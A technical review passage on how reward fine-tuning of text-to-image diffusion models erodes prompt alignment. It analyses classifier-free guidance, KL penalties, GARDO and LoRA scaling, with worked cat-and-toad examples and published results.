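Mutual information between prompt and picture separates text-conditioning erosion from diversity collapse within a prompt. With 45 equally likely prompts, its maximum is log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. A model that makes one distinct picture for each animal reaches that maximum, while a model that makes the same picture for all 45 has zero mutual information. Both models repeat a single picture within a prompt, so a row of cat pictures alone wouldn't distinguish them.

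Some of the published descriptions have the same ambiguity. Clark and colleagues describe "very similar" images and Dou and colleagues report lost variety, but neither description makes clear whether the similarity was within a prompt or across prompts. *PRDP* and Prabhudesai and colleagues both state that the images were alike across prompts, so they provide stronger evidence of erosion.

Style can shift even when prompt alignment improves. When Black and colleagues rewarded images whose descriptions matched the prompt, the images followed the prompts more closely, and nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward didn't target style. The team suggests this may have happened because animals riding bikes or washing dishes appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, or because the model describing the images could recognise simple drawings more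 easily.

If the prompt specifies a style, a shift away from it counts as erosion. Clark and colleagues tuned one model on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, and the model sometimes drew detailed images for prompts that called for something simpler.

### Recovering the prompt from the picture

The most direct test of erosion is whether someone can work out the prompt from the picture. The trained model and the reference model each generate images for a fixed list of prompts, and a judge who sees each image alongside the list picks the prompt that produced it. With 45 prompts, a judge who guesses at random will be right 2.2% of the time.

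The judge's error rate also puts a floor under the mutual information. For M equally likely prompts and an error rate e, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

I(x; c) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e · log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e). With 45 prompts, a judge who is right 90% of the time shows that the pictures carry at least 4.5 bits about the prompt. At 50% the floor is 1.8 bits, and at 2.2% it is zero. A poor judge can make the floor too low but, apart from sampling error, can't make it too high.

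The choice of judge affects what the test measures. A person, or a vision model that has never seen the tuned generator's output, will look for the requested animal, so their accuracy measures prompt alignment. A classifier trained on the tuned generator's own images can use any clue. If the generator drew a cat for every prompt but gave it a greener background for "toad", the classifier could learn to answer "toad" for those images, while a person would still answer "cat". If the classifier is accurate and the person is not, the prompt still affects the picture, but not in a way that helps the user.

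This test is easy to pass because each prompt is just an animal's name. Such a prompt specifies no count, colour or position, and a generator is likely to start ignoring those details before it ignores the main subject. A more sensitive test would use prompts that differ in a single detail, such as "two red cups" and "three red cups".

HPSv2 and PickScore respond to both how good an image looks and how well it fits the prompt, without separating the two. The people who compared images for HPSv2 were told to consider the prompt, but each comparison produced only one overall preference. Hong and colleagues group HPS and PickScore with the aesthetic score as measures of aesthetics or human preference, and put text-image alignment measures such as VQAScore in a separate category. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports that its own reward model tends to prefer an attractive image with a minor mismatch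 over a less attractive one that follows the prompt strictly. It suggests that most reward models built on general-purpose vision models share this bias.

In the *PRDP* results at β = 1, HPSv2 is 0.0042 below the reference model and PickScore is 0.0044 above it, so the two scores give opposite indications of whether alignment got worse. According to the paper, DDPO and PRDP at β = 0.1 both ignored the prompt, yet their PickScores differ by 0.0049, nearly as much as the 0.0057 gain at β = 10. A gain of this size could therefore come from better-looking pictures and could hide a small loss of alignment. *PRDP* concludes that β = 10 improved aesthetics without sacrificing alignment. This is plausible, but these two scores can't establish it.

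A simple correction would largely separate prompt-following from image quality in the scores. It takes each image's score against its own prompt and subtracts the image's average score against the other 44 prompts. Any part of the score that depends only on the image cancels out, so a model that ignores its prompts averages zero however attractive its images are. The correction needs no new images, so anyone with the outputs of an old run could apply it.

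### Newer models

The runs in which images lost the subject named in the prompt used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 and date from 2023 and 2024. It is hard to find studies that train newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, on an image-only score and also measure prompt alignment. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 cover part of the question.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DiffExp*, again trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 45 animal prompts. They tested a way of sampling more varied images during training, and used ImageReward, which takes the prompt as an input, as an independent check. Both DDPO and Prabhudesai and colleagues' method achieved higher ImageReward scores with this sampling than without it. They take this as a sign of better images rather than reward hacking. But ImageReward was also trained on people's overall preferences, so it has the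 same weakness as HPSv2 and PickScore.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, come closer to the right design. They train several methods on the aesthetic score alone and evaluate them with 12 other measures, including CLIP's measure of how well image and text match. They also compare the methods at matched aesthetic scores. Without this control, a method that had simply trained less would seem safer. Their own method scores best on fidelity (which includes the CLIP measure), diversity and richness. However, the ranking leaves out the untuned model, so it shows which method did the least damage but not how much prompt alignment was lost.

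*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) includes a training run on Aesthetic Predictor 2.5, a newer image-only scorer. The paper's main method controls the reward through the text that the reward model reads, so it can't be used with a scorer that takes no text. This run instead adds a little noise to each generated image, scores the clean and noisy versions, and trains on the contrast between them. The paper reports that this reduces reward hacking and illustrates the result with sample images.

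Better evidence of lost alignment on FLUX.1 comes from a different kind of reward, which reads part of the prompt. It checks whether the image contains the words the user requested but gives no credit for the rest of the scene. *GDRO* (2026) examines a version of FLUX.1 tuned with Flow-GRPO to produce legible writing. The reward rose to its maximum of 1.0 as the writing grew large enough to dominate the picture. When 21 people compared 20 sets of images, they preferred the untuned FLUX.1 on both prompt alignment and general quality.

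## What does classifier-free guidance do to the text signal during reward training?

The cat and toad example left out classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image models rely on. Guidance multiplies the prompt's contribution to each denoising step. Whether this makes the prompt harder for a reward to override depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference and on how training changes the two predictions that guidance combines.

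### Guidance as a built-in reward

On paper, guidance at weight w aims for the distribution

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x)^(1−w) · p(x|c)^w ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^w

where p(x) is the model's distribution without a prompt and p(c|x) is the probability that picture x came from prompt c. The second step is Bayes' rule. The result has the same form as the optimum of reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty. The starting distribution is p(x), the reward is log p(c|x), and the KL weight is 1/w. Guidance therefore works like a prompt-conditioned reward that is already inside the sampler.

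Now add an image-only reward r(x), with the guided model as the reference for the KL penalty. The optimum is

p*(x|c) ∝ p(x) · exp( w · log p(c|x) + r(x)/β )

Under "toad", a cat picture loses 4.6 · w in the first term and gains 2/β in the second. At w = 5, the setting Black and colleagues used, the log-odds against a cat rise from 4.6 to 23, and the switching point falls from β = 0.435 to 0.087. At β = 0.25, where the unguided model drew cats 97% of the time, the guided optimum contains one cat in 3.2 million pictures. Guidance multiplies the log-odds by exactly w here because the model draws both animals equally often without a prompt.

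This protection is limited. Most toads still turn into cats at a β of 0.05, and the protection extends only to what the network has learned. If the model draws much the same pictures for "two red cups" and "three red cups", p(c|x) barely differs between a picture of two cups and one of three, so multiplying its logarithm by five adds almost nothing.

Guidance should also keep off-prompt pictures out of the training batches. Without guidance, about one in five groups of 24 pictures for "toad" includes a cat. Under the formal target at w = 5, about one group in 400 million does, and a policy-gradient method can't reinforce a picture it never samples. But a method that differentiates the reward doesn't need to sample a cat, because the gradient can make a toad's pixels more like a cat's.

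Chae and colleagues give up some of this protection to get more varied training images. They set w very low in the early denoising steps and return it to an ordinary 5 or 7.5 later. The early steps mostly determine the image's content, so under an image-only reward this schedule should let more pictures of the wrong subject into training. Their ImageReward scores rose, but the method also gives extra weight to random words of the prompt, which may have offset any harm.

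### What guided sampling really produces

Guidance doesn't sample exactly from its formal target, p_w. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the mismatch to the noisy steps. A correct sampler would need predictions for images drawn from p_w with noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to p(x) and p(x|c) separately and combines the results, which gives a different distribution at every noise level above zero.

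One simple case can be solved exactly. The prompt is a number c drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the "picture" is c plus noise of variance 1. For the prompt c = 0, the ordinary conditional distribution has variance 1, and the target defined by the guidance formula has variance 2/(w + 1), where w is the guidance weight. At w = 5, the target variance is 0.33, but a guided sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives 0.22 and a deterministic one gives 0.06. Both samplers therefore reduce variety more than the formula predicts, and their distributions differ, although they would be the same without guidance.

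The other example is closer to cats and toads, with two well-separated clusters and one prompt for each. Each prompt already selects its own cluster, so the formal target is almost the same as the ordinary conditional distribution. Guided sampling still moves the average away from the cluster's centre, and the deterministic sampler also distorts the cluster's shape.

Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, in the limit of very small steps, guided sampling with fresh noise is equivalent to alternating two moves. One denoises towards the ordinary conditional distribution, and the other nudges the picture towards a sharpened distribution with weight 2w − 1, which is 9 when w = 5. The second move is too brief at each noise level to reach that distribution. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) cites a result that guidance recovers the ordinary conditional distribution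 in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, where w wouldn't multiply the log-odds.

*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee, that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x) for a broad class of distributions. 1/p(c|x) is large when the prompt is hard to guess from the picture. For "toad" in the reference model, the average is 2. Half of it comes from the one picture in a hundred that shows a cat, so guidance can lower it substantially only by making cats rarer. Guidance may still make some individual pictures worse. The proof assumes accurate predictions both with and without the prompt, and reward fine-tuning changes those predictions.

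### How a reward moves the two predictions

Let g be the direction in which a small change to the guided prediction would raise the reward. The guided prediction is w · ε(xₜ, c) + (1 − w) · ε(xₜ), so by the chain rule the gradient is

- w · g for the conditional prediction, ε(xₜ, c)
- (1 − w) · g for the unconditional prediction, ε(xₜ)

At w = 5, these are 5g and −4g. The same multipliers apply to DDPO when it trains through guidance, because the guided prediction sets the centre of each denoising step.

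Because of the minus sign, training pushes the unconditional prediction away from outputs that earn a high reward. Guidance extrapolates away from that prediction, so making it worse improves the guided picture's score. If the two predictions could move independently, a step of size η would shift the guided prediction by 25ηg through the conditional part and by 16ηg through the unconditional part, so nearly two fifths of the change would come from making the unconditional prediction worse.

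Whether a user can later recover the prompt by raising the guidance scale w depends on how training divides the shift. If d is the reference model's text term, ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ), and s is a shift that raises the reward, the trained model's guided prediction contains w · d plus some multiple of s.

| What training shifts | Reward shift in the guided prediction | Reward shift per unit of text, w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
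| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional prediction only, by s | w · s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both predictions, by s | s | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Conditional by s, unconditional by −s | (2w − 1) · s | 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Raising the guidance scale w strengthens the text signal relative to the reward's effect only if training has shifted the conditional and unconditional predictions in the same direction. If training has shifted only the conditional prediction, guidance amplifies the reward's effect as much as the text signal. If the two predictions have shifted in opposite directions, guidance amplifies the reward's effect more than the text signal.

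Guidance can amplify or reverse a learned preference for cats, depending on whether training also tilts the unconditional distribution. Suppose training at β = 0.25 tilts the conditional distribution so that, without guidance, the model draws cats for "toad" 97% of the time, at odds of 30 to 1. If the unconditional distribution is unchanged, it still gives cats and toads equal probability. The difference between the two distributions under "toad" then favours cats, and the formal target at w = 5 has fewer than one toad in 20 million pictures. If training has tilted the unconditional distribution too, its odds are 2,981 to 1 in favour of cats. The conditional preference for cats is weaker than that, so the difference favours toads, and the formal target has one cat in 3.2 million pictures.

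More generally, if the conditional prediction moves by a · s and the unconditional one by b · s, the reward shift per unit of text is

(a − b) + b/w

Raising w lowers this ratio whenever b is positive, though never below a − b.

### Shared weights

A real model makes both predictions with the same network, so they can't move independently. As a rough model, let ρ be the amount by which an update that moves one prediction by one unit also moves the other. When training goes through the guided prediction, the shifts are proportional to

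a = w − (w − 1) · ρ and b = w · ρ − (w − 1)

If ρ = 1, the conditional and unconditional shifts both equal 1, so the predictions move together. If ρ = 0 and w = 5, the conditional shift is 5 and the unconditional shift is −4. The unconditional prediction moves towards higher reward only if ρ exceeds (w − 1)/w, which is 0.8 at w = 5. Stronger guidance during training raises this threshold.

Training only the conditional prediction gives a = 1 and b = ρ. At ρ = 0.9, raising the guidance scale w from 1 to 5 after this training cuts the reward shift per unit of text by 72%. After training through guidance at w = 5, the same increase cuts it by only 29%. Training through guidance may therefore make prompt-following harder to recover by turning guidance up.

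This derivation assumes small steps, and no single ρ describes a real network. The overlap is probably large, since both predictions come from the same noisy picture and differ only in the text input. It may be smaller in the cross-attention layers, where the text enters and where Clark and colleagues placed some of their trained weights. If an image-only reward favours the same look for every prompt, the changes it makes to the unconditional prediction add up across prompts, whereas those from a prompt-conditioned reward would partly cancel.

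A KL penalty measured on guided predictions doesn't determine how the shift is divided between the conditional and unconditional predictions. If the conditional prediction moves by 4 units and the unconditional one by 5 in the same direction, the guided prediction at w = 5 doesn't change, because 5 × 4 − 4 × 5 = 0. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the guided prediction has changed at every other guidance weight.

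Testing this would take four predictions for each noisy picture, from the reference and tuned models, each with and without the prompt. Subtracting the reference predictions from the tuned ones gives the conditional and unconditional shifts, and their average over many prompts estimates the part due to an image-only reward. Raising w should bring the subject back if the unconditional shift is about as large as the conditional one and points the same way, but it shouldn't help if the unconditional shift is near zero or points the opposite way. The experimenter could then sample at several values of w and have a judge pick the prompt for each picture.

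### An exact tilt of both distributions

Tilting both distributions by exp(r(x)/β) might seem to guarantee equal shifts. For clean pictures it does, since

log p*(x|c) − log p*(x) = log p(x|c) − log p(x) + a constant

The reward cancels, and the guidance term, which depends on how this difference changes from picture to picture, stays the same.

But the sampler spends nearly all its steps on noisy pictures, where the reward isn't yet fixed. Adding noise to the tilted distribution gives

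log p*ₜ(xₜ|c) = log pₜ(xₜ|c) + log E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ, c ] − log Z(c)

The expectation runs over the clean pictures x₀ that could lie behind xₜ. Jiao and colleagues use expectations of this kind to build a sampler that steers towards a reward. The unconditional version has the same expectation without c, and the two differ whenever the prompt helps to predict what the finished picture will be. The guidance term therefore changes by the gradient of

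log E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ, c ] − log E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ ]

This gradient disappears at both ends of sampling. With no noise left, xₜ determines the reward, so the two expectations are equal. In pure noise, xₜ contains no information about the finished picture, so neither expectation varies with xₜ. At intermediate noise levels, the reward remains in the guidance term.

When a noisy picture could equally well be a cat or a toad, the network's best estimate of the clean image is a blend of the two, weighted by their probabilities.

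| Share of cat in the estimate | Reference model | Both distributions tilted at β = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the prompt "toad" | 1% | 96.8% |
| Without a prompt | 50% | 99.97% |
| Prompt's contribution | 49 points towards toad | 3.2 points towards toad |

The tilt moves the conditional estimate by 96 points but the unconditional one by only 50. At w = 5 the guided estimate is 99.97 − 5 × 3.2, or 84% cat, and bringing it back to 50% would take a w of about 16. Under the formal target, only one sample in 3.2 million would be a cat, but a real sampler would lean towards a cat at the stage when it settles what the picture shows. Even in the most favourable case, turning up guidance restores less of the text signal than the clean-image formula predicts.

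### Reward training with and without guidance

The first direct evidence comes from an appendix in which Black and colleagues describe "CFG training". They first tuned only the conditional prediction while still sampling with guidance. They left the unconditional prediction alone because a reward may depend on the prompt, which makes it unclear what a prediction made without the prompt should learn. Performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated, which worsened the samples used to train the next round. Training the guided prediction with a fixed guidance weight of w = 5 solved the problem.

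The published comparison used a simpler method than DDPO. Each round of that method generated 10,000 pictures, kept the top-scoring tenth for each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on them with the ordinary denoising loss. CFG training made no difference after one round but was essential in later ones.

This fits the conditional-only row of the table above, where guidance multiplies the learned shift by w. The same procedure could also go wrong without any reward. If the conditional prediction learned to match its own guided samples exactly, it would already contain guidance at w = 5, and guiding it again would raise the effective weight to 25, exaggerating the text signal rather than eroding it. Black and colleagues' comparison measures reward, not prompt alignment, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

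Black and colleagues' reason for leaving the unconditional prediction alone doesn't apply to an image-only reward, which gives an image the same score with or without a prompt. A developer could fine-tune both predictions on the same high-scoring images by replacing some of the prompts with the empty marker, as in the first stage of training. That should make the shifts in the two predictions more similar, though Black and colleagues didn't try it.

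Clark and colleagues found much less sensitivity to guidance in ReFL, which trains without it. Adding guidance left the score about the same. They suggest that fine-tuning may make up for the missing guidance, much as other researchers have trained unguided models to reproduce the output of guided ones. Their own method, DRaFT, used a guidance weight of 7.5 in both training and testing.

The two findings are compatible if the damage in the first came from a mismatch between generation and training. Black and colleagues' failed version generated pictures with guidance but trained a prediction without it, whereas ReFL without guidance omits it from both steps. ReFL's reward in this test was HPSv2, which takes the prompt as input and can therefore train an unguided model to follow it more closely. An image-only reward doesn't take the prompt as input, so it may train the unguided model to produce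 the polished look that guidance usually adds, but not the closer match to the text.

### Training without any guidance

Several recent methods drop guidance from reward training. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) lists as one drawback of existing group-relative methods that they are complicated to combine with guidance, which requires both a conditional and an unconditional model. Its own method uses no guidance; it generates images, adds noise to them, and trains the network to move towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones.

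At w = 1, the reward's gradient reaches only the conditional prediction, and the built-in reward for matching the prompt disappears. In the cat and toad example, the switching point returns to 0.435. The effect on prompt alignment should therefore depend on how much of the prompt the external reward covers.

In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned either on the GenEval checks or on an OCR reward, which depends only on whether the picture contains the requested words. After tuning, they measured CLIPScore, CLIP's rating of how well an image matches its text, on a separate set of prompts. They ran Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), another method that trains on pictures with noise added back, both with and without guidance, and compared it with their own method, Centered Reward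 Distillation (CRD).

| Model | CLIPScore after GenEval reward | CLIPScore after OCR reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 27.99 | 27.99 |
| AWM without guidance | 26.99 | 24.54 |
| AWM with guidance | 28.86 | 28.70 |
| *DiffusionNFT* | 27.25 | 24.08 |
| CRD, sampled without guidance | 28.44 | 28.48 |
| CRD, sampled at w = 3 | 29.00 | 29.16 |

Both older methods lost prompt alignment when trained without guidance, and they lost three to five times as much under the OCR reward, which ignores most of the prompt. This loss doesn't show in the task scores, where AWM reached 97% on the OCR task without guidance and 96% with it. The true loss may be larger, because Zhu and colleagues report results from early checkpoints of AWM and *DiffusionNFT*, before reward hacking became severe.

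The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance during training. Guidance at sampling time raises CLIPScore by itself, and the unguided AWM model was presumably sampled without it. For CRD trained on the OCR reward, sampling with guidance at w = 3 added 0.7 points, much less than the 4.2-point gap between the two AWM runs. But CRD had already learned part of the effect of guidance, so a model that hadn't might gain more from guided sampling.

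These methods also update their reference model during training, which adds to the drift. Zhu and colleagues show that if each round reaches its exact optimum and then becomes the next reference, the tilt after K rounds is exp(K · r/β). In the cat and toad example, one round at β = 1 gives 7% cats for "toad". Four rounds are equivalent to one round at β = 0.25, which gives 97%. In practice, the methods move the reference gradually, so the tilt builds up more slowly.

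CRD trains and samples without guidance but uses it in the penalty, which is the squared distance between the tuned model's prediction and the original model's guided prediction at w = 4.5. Without a reward, this penalty would train the model to match the original model's guided predictions. The guided model is therefore the reference, as in the calculation that lowered the switching point to 0.087. CRD scored higher than the untuned model on CLIPScore under both rewards, though it differs from the other methods in several ways besides the penalty.

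Adding guidance when sampling from the finished CRD model raised CLIPScore further, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to stronger text conditioning and incomplete imitation of the guided model. However, accuracy on the OCR task fell from 92% to 87% at w = 3. None of these runs used a purely image-only reward. The OCR results suggest that such a reward would do at least as much harm in unguided training, but this is an extrapolation.

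### Turning the reward down instead

When raising w amplifies the reward along with the text, a user can reduce the reward's shift directly. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, run the reference and tuned models side by side and mix their predictions at every step:

mixed prediction = (1 − λ) · reference + λ · tuned

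This is the reference model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1, and it extrapolates further towards the reward when λ is above 1. If the tuned model has reached the KL-regularised optimum, the formal target is the optimum for a KL weight of β/λ. For the cat and toad model tuned at β = 0.25, setting λ to 0.25 would be like training at β = 1, and the share of cats among images for the prompt "toad" would fall from 97% to 7%.

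If the user applies the same mixing to the conditional and unconditional predictions, λ scales both shifts. The reward shift per unit of text becomes λ · [(a − b) + b/w], so lowering λ helps regardless of how training divided the shift between the two predictions. Sampling with this method requires predictions from both models.

Jin and colleagues tested the β/λ rule on a one-dimensional mixture of two bell curves, and the sampled distributions closely matched the predicted ones. They also varied λ for Stable Diffusion 1.4 models tuned with DDPO on file size, an image-only reward. For the model rewarded for small files, the compression ratio was 0.45 at λ = 1 and 0.75 at λ = 0.4, so a smaller λ weakened the reward's effect. For the model rewarded for large files, the ratio rose from 1.35 at λ = 1 to 1.43 at λ = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at λ = 3, whereas the theory predicts a continued rise.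 They report no measure of prompt alignment for these models, so it remains a prediction that a low λ recovers the prompt.

Like classifier-free guidance, the mixing rule combines predictions at each noise level, which doesn't sample exactly from the combined distribution. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that the link to β assumes training has converged and doesn't strictly hold for group-relative methods, which have a different optimum.

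A reward can also adjust guidance without changing the generator. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues learn a guidance weight that varies with the prompt and the denoising step. When they used CLIP's match between image and text as the reward, the learned weights improved prompt alignment. An image-only reward could have the opposite effect, because lowering w weakens the influence of a prompt whose subject scores poorly. The generator's predictions would stay the same, so restoring the usual weight would undo the harm.

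## Does staying close to the original model keep it following the prompt?

A KL penalty compares the tuned model with the reference model, so the prompt matters only through the pictures the reference model would generate for it. Off-prompt pictures raise the penalty because the reference model rarely generates them. If a group of pictures has total probability q under the reference model for a given prompt, moving all of that prompt's probability onto the group makes the penalty at least β · ln(1/q). At q = 1%, that is about 4.6β.

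The penalty is therefore weakest for prompts that the reference model already handles badly. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium failed 84% of the time on Zhang and Liu's prompts about spatial relations, so giving up the remaining 16% would move a model only 0.17 nats away from it. The penalty has a similar weakness with loosely specified prompts. Fan and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to draw whiskey-related pictures for "Four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand. A penalty for departing from that model would favor whiskey pictures over flowers. Training on ImageReward, which takes the prompt as input, produced roses and raised the average reward from −0.52 to 1.12. Short prompts made of common words are probably the most vulnerable to this problem, since web captions attach such words to very different pictures.

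Staying close to the original model can also preserve its failures. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects as requested, then tested it on requests for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. The trained model succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty for moving away from the original, and 9% with the penalty set at β = 0.04.

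The penalty also doesn't distinguish changes the developer wants from those they don't. Suppose the reference model paints the toad in oils 1% of the time and draws a cat 1% of the time. Switching entirely to either moves the model 4.6 nats from the reference. A β low enough to allow the oil paintings also allows the cats, if the cats score just as high.

### Why β values don't transfer

*PRDP* used KL weights of up to 10, while He and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.04. The strength of the penalties can't be compared by these numbers alone, because the rewards have different scales and each team computes the penalty differently. Fan and colleagues add up the divergences over all the denoising steps and put a separate weight on the reward, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. Clark and colleagues use the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' noise predictions, only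 at the last step. Jena and colleagues add up that distance over all the steps but calculate gradients only through the last few.

A KL weight that works for one model can fail for another, even with the same code. Jena and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL. With PickScore as the reward, SDXL made high-quality images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight took 32 GPU-hours to test.

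At the exact optimum, a stronger penalty can only bring a model closer to its reference, so something in the training procedure must have caused the breakdown. One possible cause is that the gradients cover only the last steps. Reporting the divergence each model reached, measured in the same way, would make results easier to compare than reporting β.

### Does the penalty change the outcome or only the speed?

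Some results suggest that a strong enough penalty lets a developer raise the score while keeping prompt alignment. *PRDP*'s run at β = 10 is the main example with an image-only reward. Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", with and without a penalty. The penalised model scored high on both ImageReward and aesthetics, while the unpenalised one sometimes made oversaturated images with unnatural shapes. But their reward takes the prompt as input, so the penalty didn't have to preserve prompt alignment by itself.

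Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) take the opposite view in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They agree that a KL penalty slows the growth of the reward, but they found similar reward hacking in penalised and unpenalised runs that had reached similar rewards. They concluded that the penalty mainly delays reward hacking. Black and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2023.

Liang and colleagues' conclusion holds exactly in one idealised case, where each unpenalised update multiplies every picture's probability by exp(η · r(x)) and renormalises. After k updates, the model is the reference model tilted by exp(kη · r(x)), which is the KL-regularised optimum for β = 1/(kη). The unpenalised run therefore passes through every penalised optimum in turn, and adding the penalty only determines where along that path training stops.

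Other kinds of update take other paths, so two models with the same average score can treat the prompt differently. Adding a third picture to the example shows how much they can differ. Under "toad", the reference model now draws a plain toad 89% of the time (score 5), a beautiful toad 10% of the time (score 6.5) and a cat 1% of the time (score 7). The last column below gives the range of cat shares possible for any model with the same average score.

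| KL weight β | Average score for "toad" | Cats at the KL optimum | Cats possible at that average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 5.17 | 1% | 0–9% |
| 1 | 5.58 | 5% | 0–29% |
| 0.5 | 6.19 | 16% | 0–60% |
| 0.25 | 6.69 | 42% | 38–85% |

So both sides can be right, at different levels of reward. No toad scores above 6.5, so a model that averages 6.69 must draw cats at least 38% of the time, whatever method trained it. At an average of 6.19, a model could draw no cats or draw more cats than toads, and the training method matters a great deal.

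Other models can follow the prompt better than the KL optimum while reaching the same average reward. At an average of 6.19, the KL optimum produces 16% cats because this keeps its divergence from the original model to 1.15 nats, while reaching that average with toads alone would raise it to 1.35. Training without a KL penalty can produce fewer cats. Under the equation that Sinha and colleagues derived for plain policy-gradient training, the beautiful toads, which start out more probable than the cats, gain probability much faster, and only about 2% of the pictures are cats when the average reaches 6.19. This result assumes that each picture has its own adjustable parameter, which isn't true of a real generator.

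The published evidence doesn't settle how real runs behave. *PRDP* compared only finished models. The unpenalised run must have passed the penalised run's final score during training, but the comparison doesn't include how well the unpenalised model followed the prompt at that point. Liang and colleagues describe their comparison at equal reward but give no figures.

Liang and colleagues also switched off classifier-free guidance in all their experiments, which may have weakened the penalty's protection. Without guidance, their untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passed only 20% of the GenEval checks on counts, colours and positions. For the same model, He and colleagues report 63%, presumably with guidance. A penalty that pulls a model towards a reference with a 20% pass rate can't do much to keep it following the prompt.

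### Penalising only the suspicious images

He and colleagues offer better evidence at equal reward. Their method, GARDO, applies the KL penalty to only about a tenth of the images in each batch, chosen because the trained reward seems to overrate them. For each image x, it calculates

U(x) = w(x) − [ w₁(x) + w₂(x) ] / 2

where w is the share of the batch that x beats on the trained reward, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares it beats on the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. The images with the highest U receive the penalty.

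GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current model so that the penalty doesn't stall training. To encourage variety, it gives more weight to good images that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on an OCR reward, which checks only the requested words. They then used GenEval to test aspects of prompt-following that the reward didn't cover.

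| Model | Training steps | OCR accuracy | GenEval | CLIPScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | – | 0.58 | 0.63 | 28.2 |
| No penalty, usual normalisation | 600 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 27.9 |
| No penalty, no division by standard deviation | 600 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 28.0 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 28.6 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 600 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 28.7 |
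| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 28.7 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 28.7 |

With the ordinary penalty, the GenEval score stayed at its original level but the OCR score was lower than without the penalty, so this row fits either view of what the penalty does. GARDO's rows are harder to explain as slower training. At the same OCR accuracy of 0.92, the unpenalised model scored 0.57 on GenEval and GARDO scored 0.65, so two models with the same reward can differ in how well they follow the rest of the prompt.

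The table also supports an earlier point about normalisation. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised GenEval from 0.52 to 0.57 and barely lowered OCR accuracy.

No one seems to have tested GARDO on an image-only reward, but its formula suggests that the prompt would still influence training. If the aesthetic score were the trained reward, w and w₁ would be equal, and U would be half the difference between an image's standing on the aesthetic score and its standing on ImageReward. A beautiful cat generated for the prompt "toad" would have a high U, because its standing on ImageReward, which depends on the prompt, would be low. ImageReward would therefore affect which images are penalised, so a success wouldn't show that staying close to the reference model is enough to keep the generator following the prompt.

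Replacing the reference model has a drawback too, because each replacement lets the bias from the reward build up further. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, GARDO's OCR accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but its GenEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, which is lower than the untuned model's score.

### Weakening the tuned model afterwards

A developer can also train without a penalty and scale back the added weights afterwards, as Dou and colleagues did. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the addition to each frozen weight matrix W₀ is the product BA of two thin matrices. Multiplying it by a number s gives

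W = W₀ + s · BA

Setting s = 0 gives the reference model, and s = 1 gives the tuned one. The developer can try many values of s on one trained model, but each new β needs another training run. Sampling also takes no longer than before, unlike in Jin and colleagues' method, which runs both networks and mixes their predictions.

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained on HPSv2 and checked whether the improvement carried over to PickScore, a reward the model hadn't trained on. LoRA scaling worked best. However, both rewards mix image quality with prompt alignment, so the test can't show which method preserved alignment. It may also underrate the KL penalty, which they computed only at the last denoising step.

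Jena and colleagues show that LoRA scaling is itself a kind of penalty for leaving the original model. Near the tuned weights θ*, they approximate the training loss by a quadratic with curvature matrix H, then add a penalty a · (θ − θ_ref)ᵀ H (θ − θ_ref) for distance from the original weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ = θ_ref + (θ* − θ_ref) / (1 + a)

This is LoRA scaling with s = 1/(1 + a), so a penalty with a = 1 halves the added weights. The approximation holds only close to θ*, so it may fail when the weights change a lot.

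This formula doesn't depend on the prompt. Scaling reduces every learned change by the same proportion, so developers can't rely on it to keep a new painting style while restoring a lost subject. How much of the style remains and how much of the subject returns at s = 0.5 depends on the network, and a developer would have to measure both.

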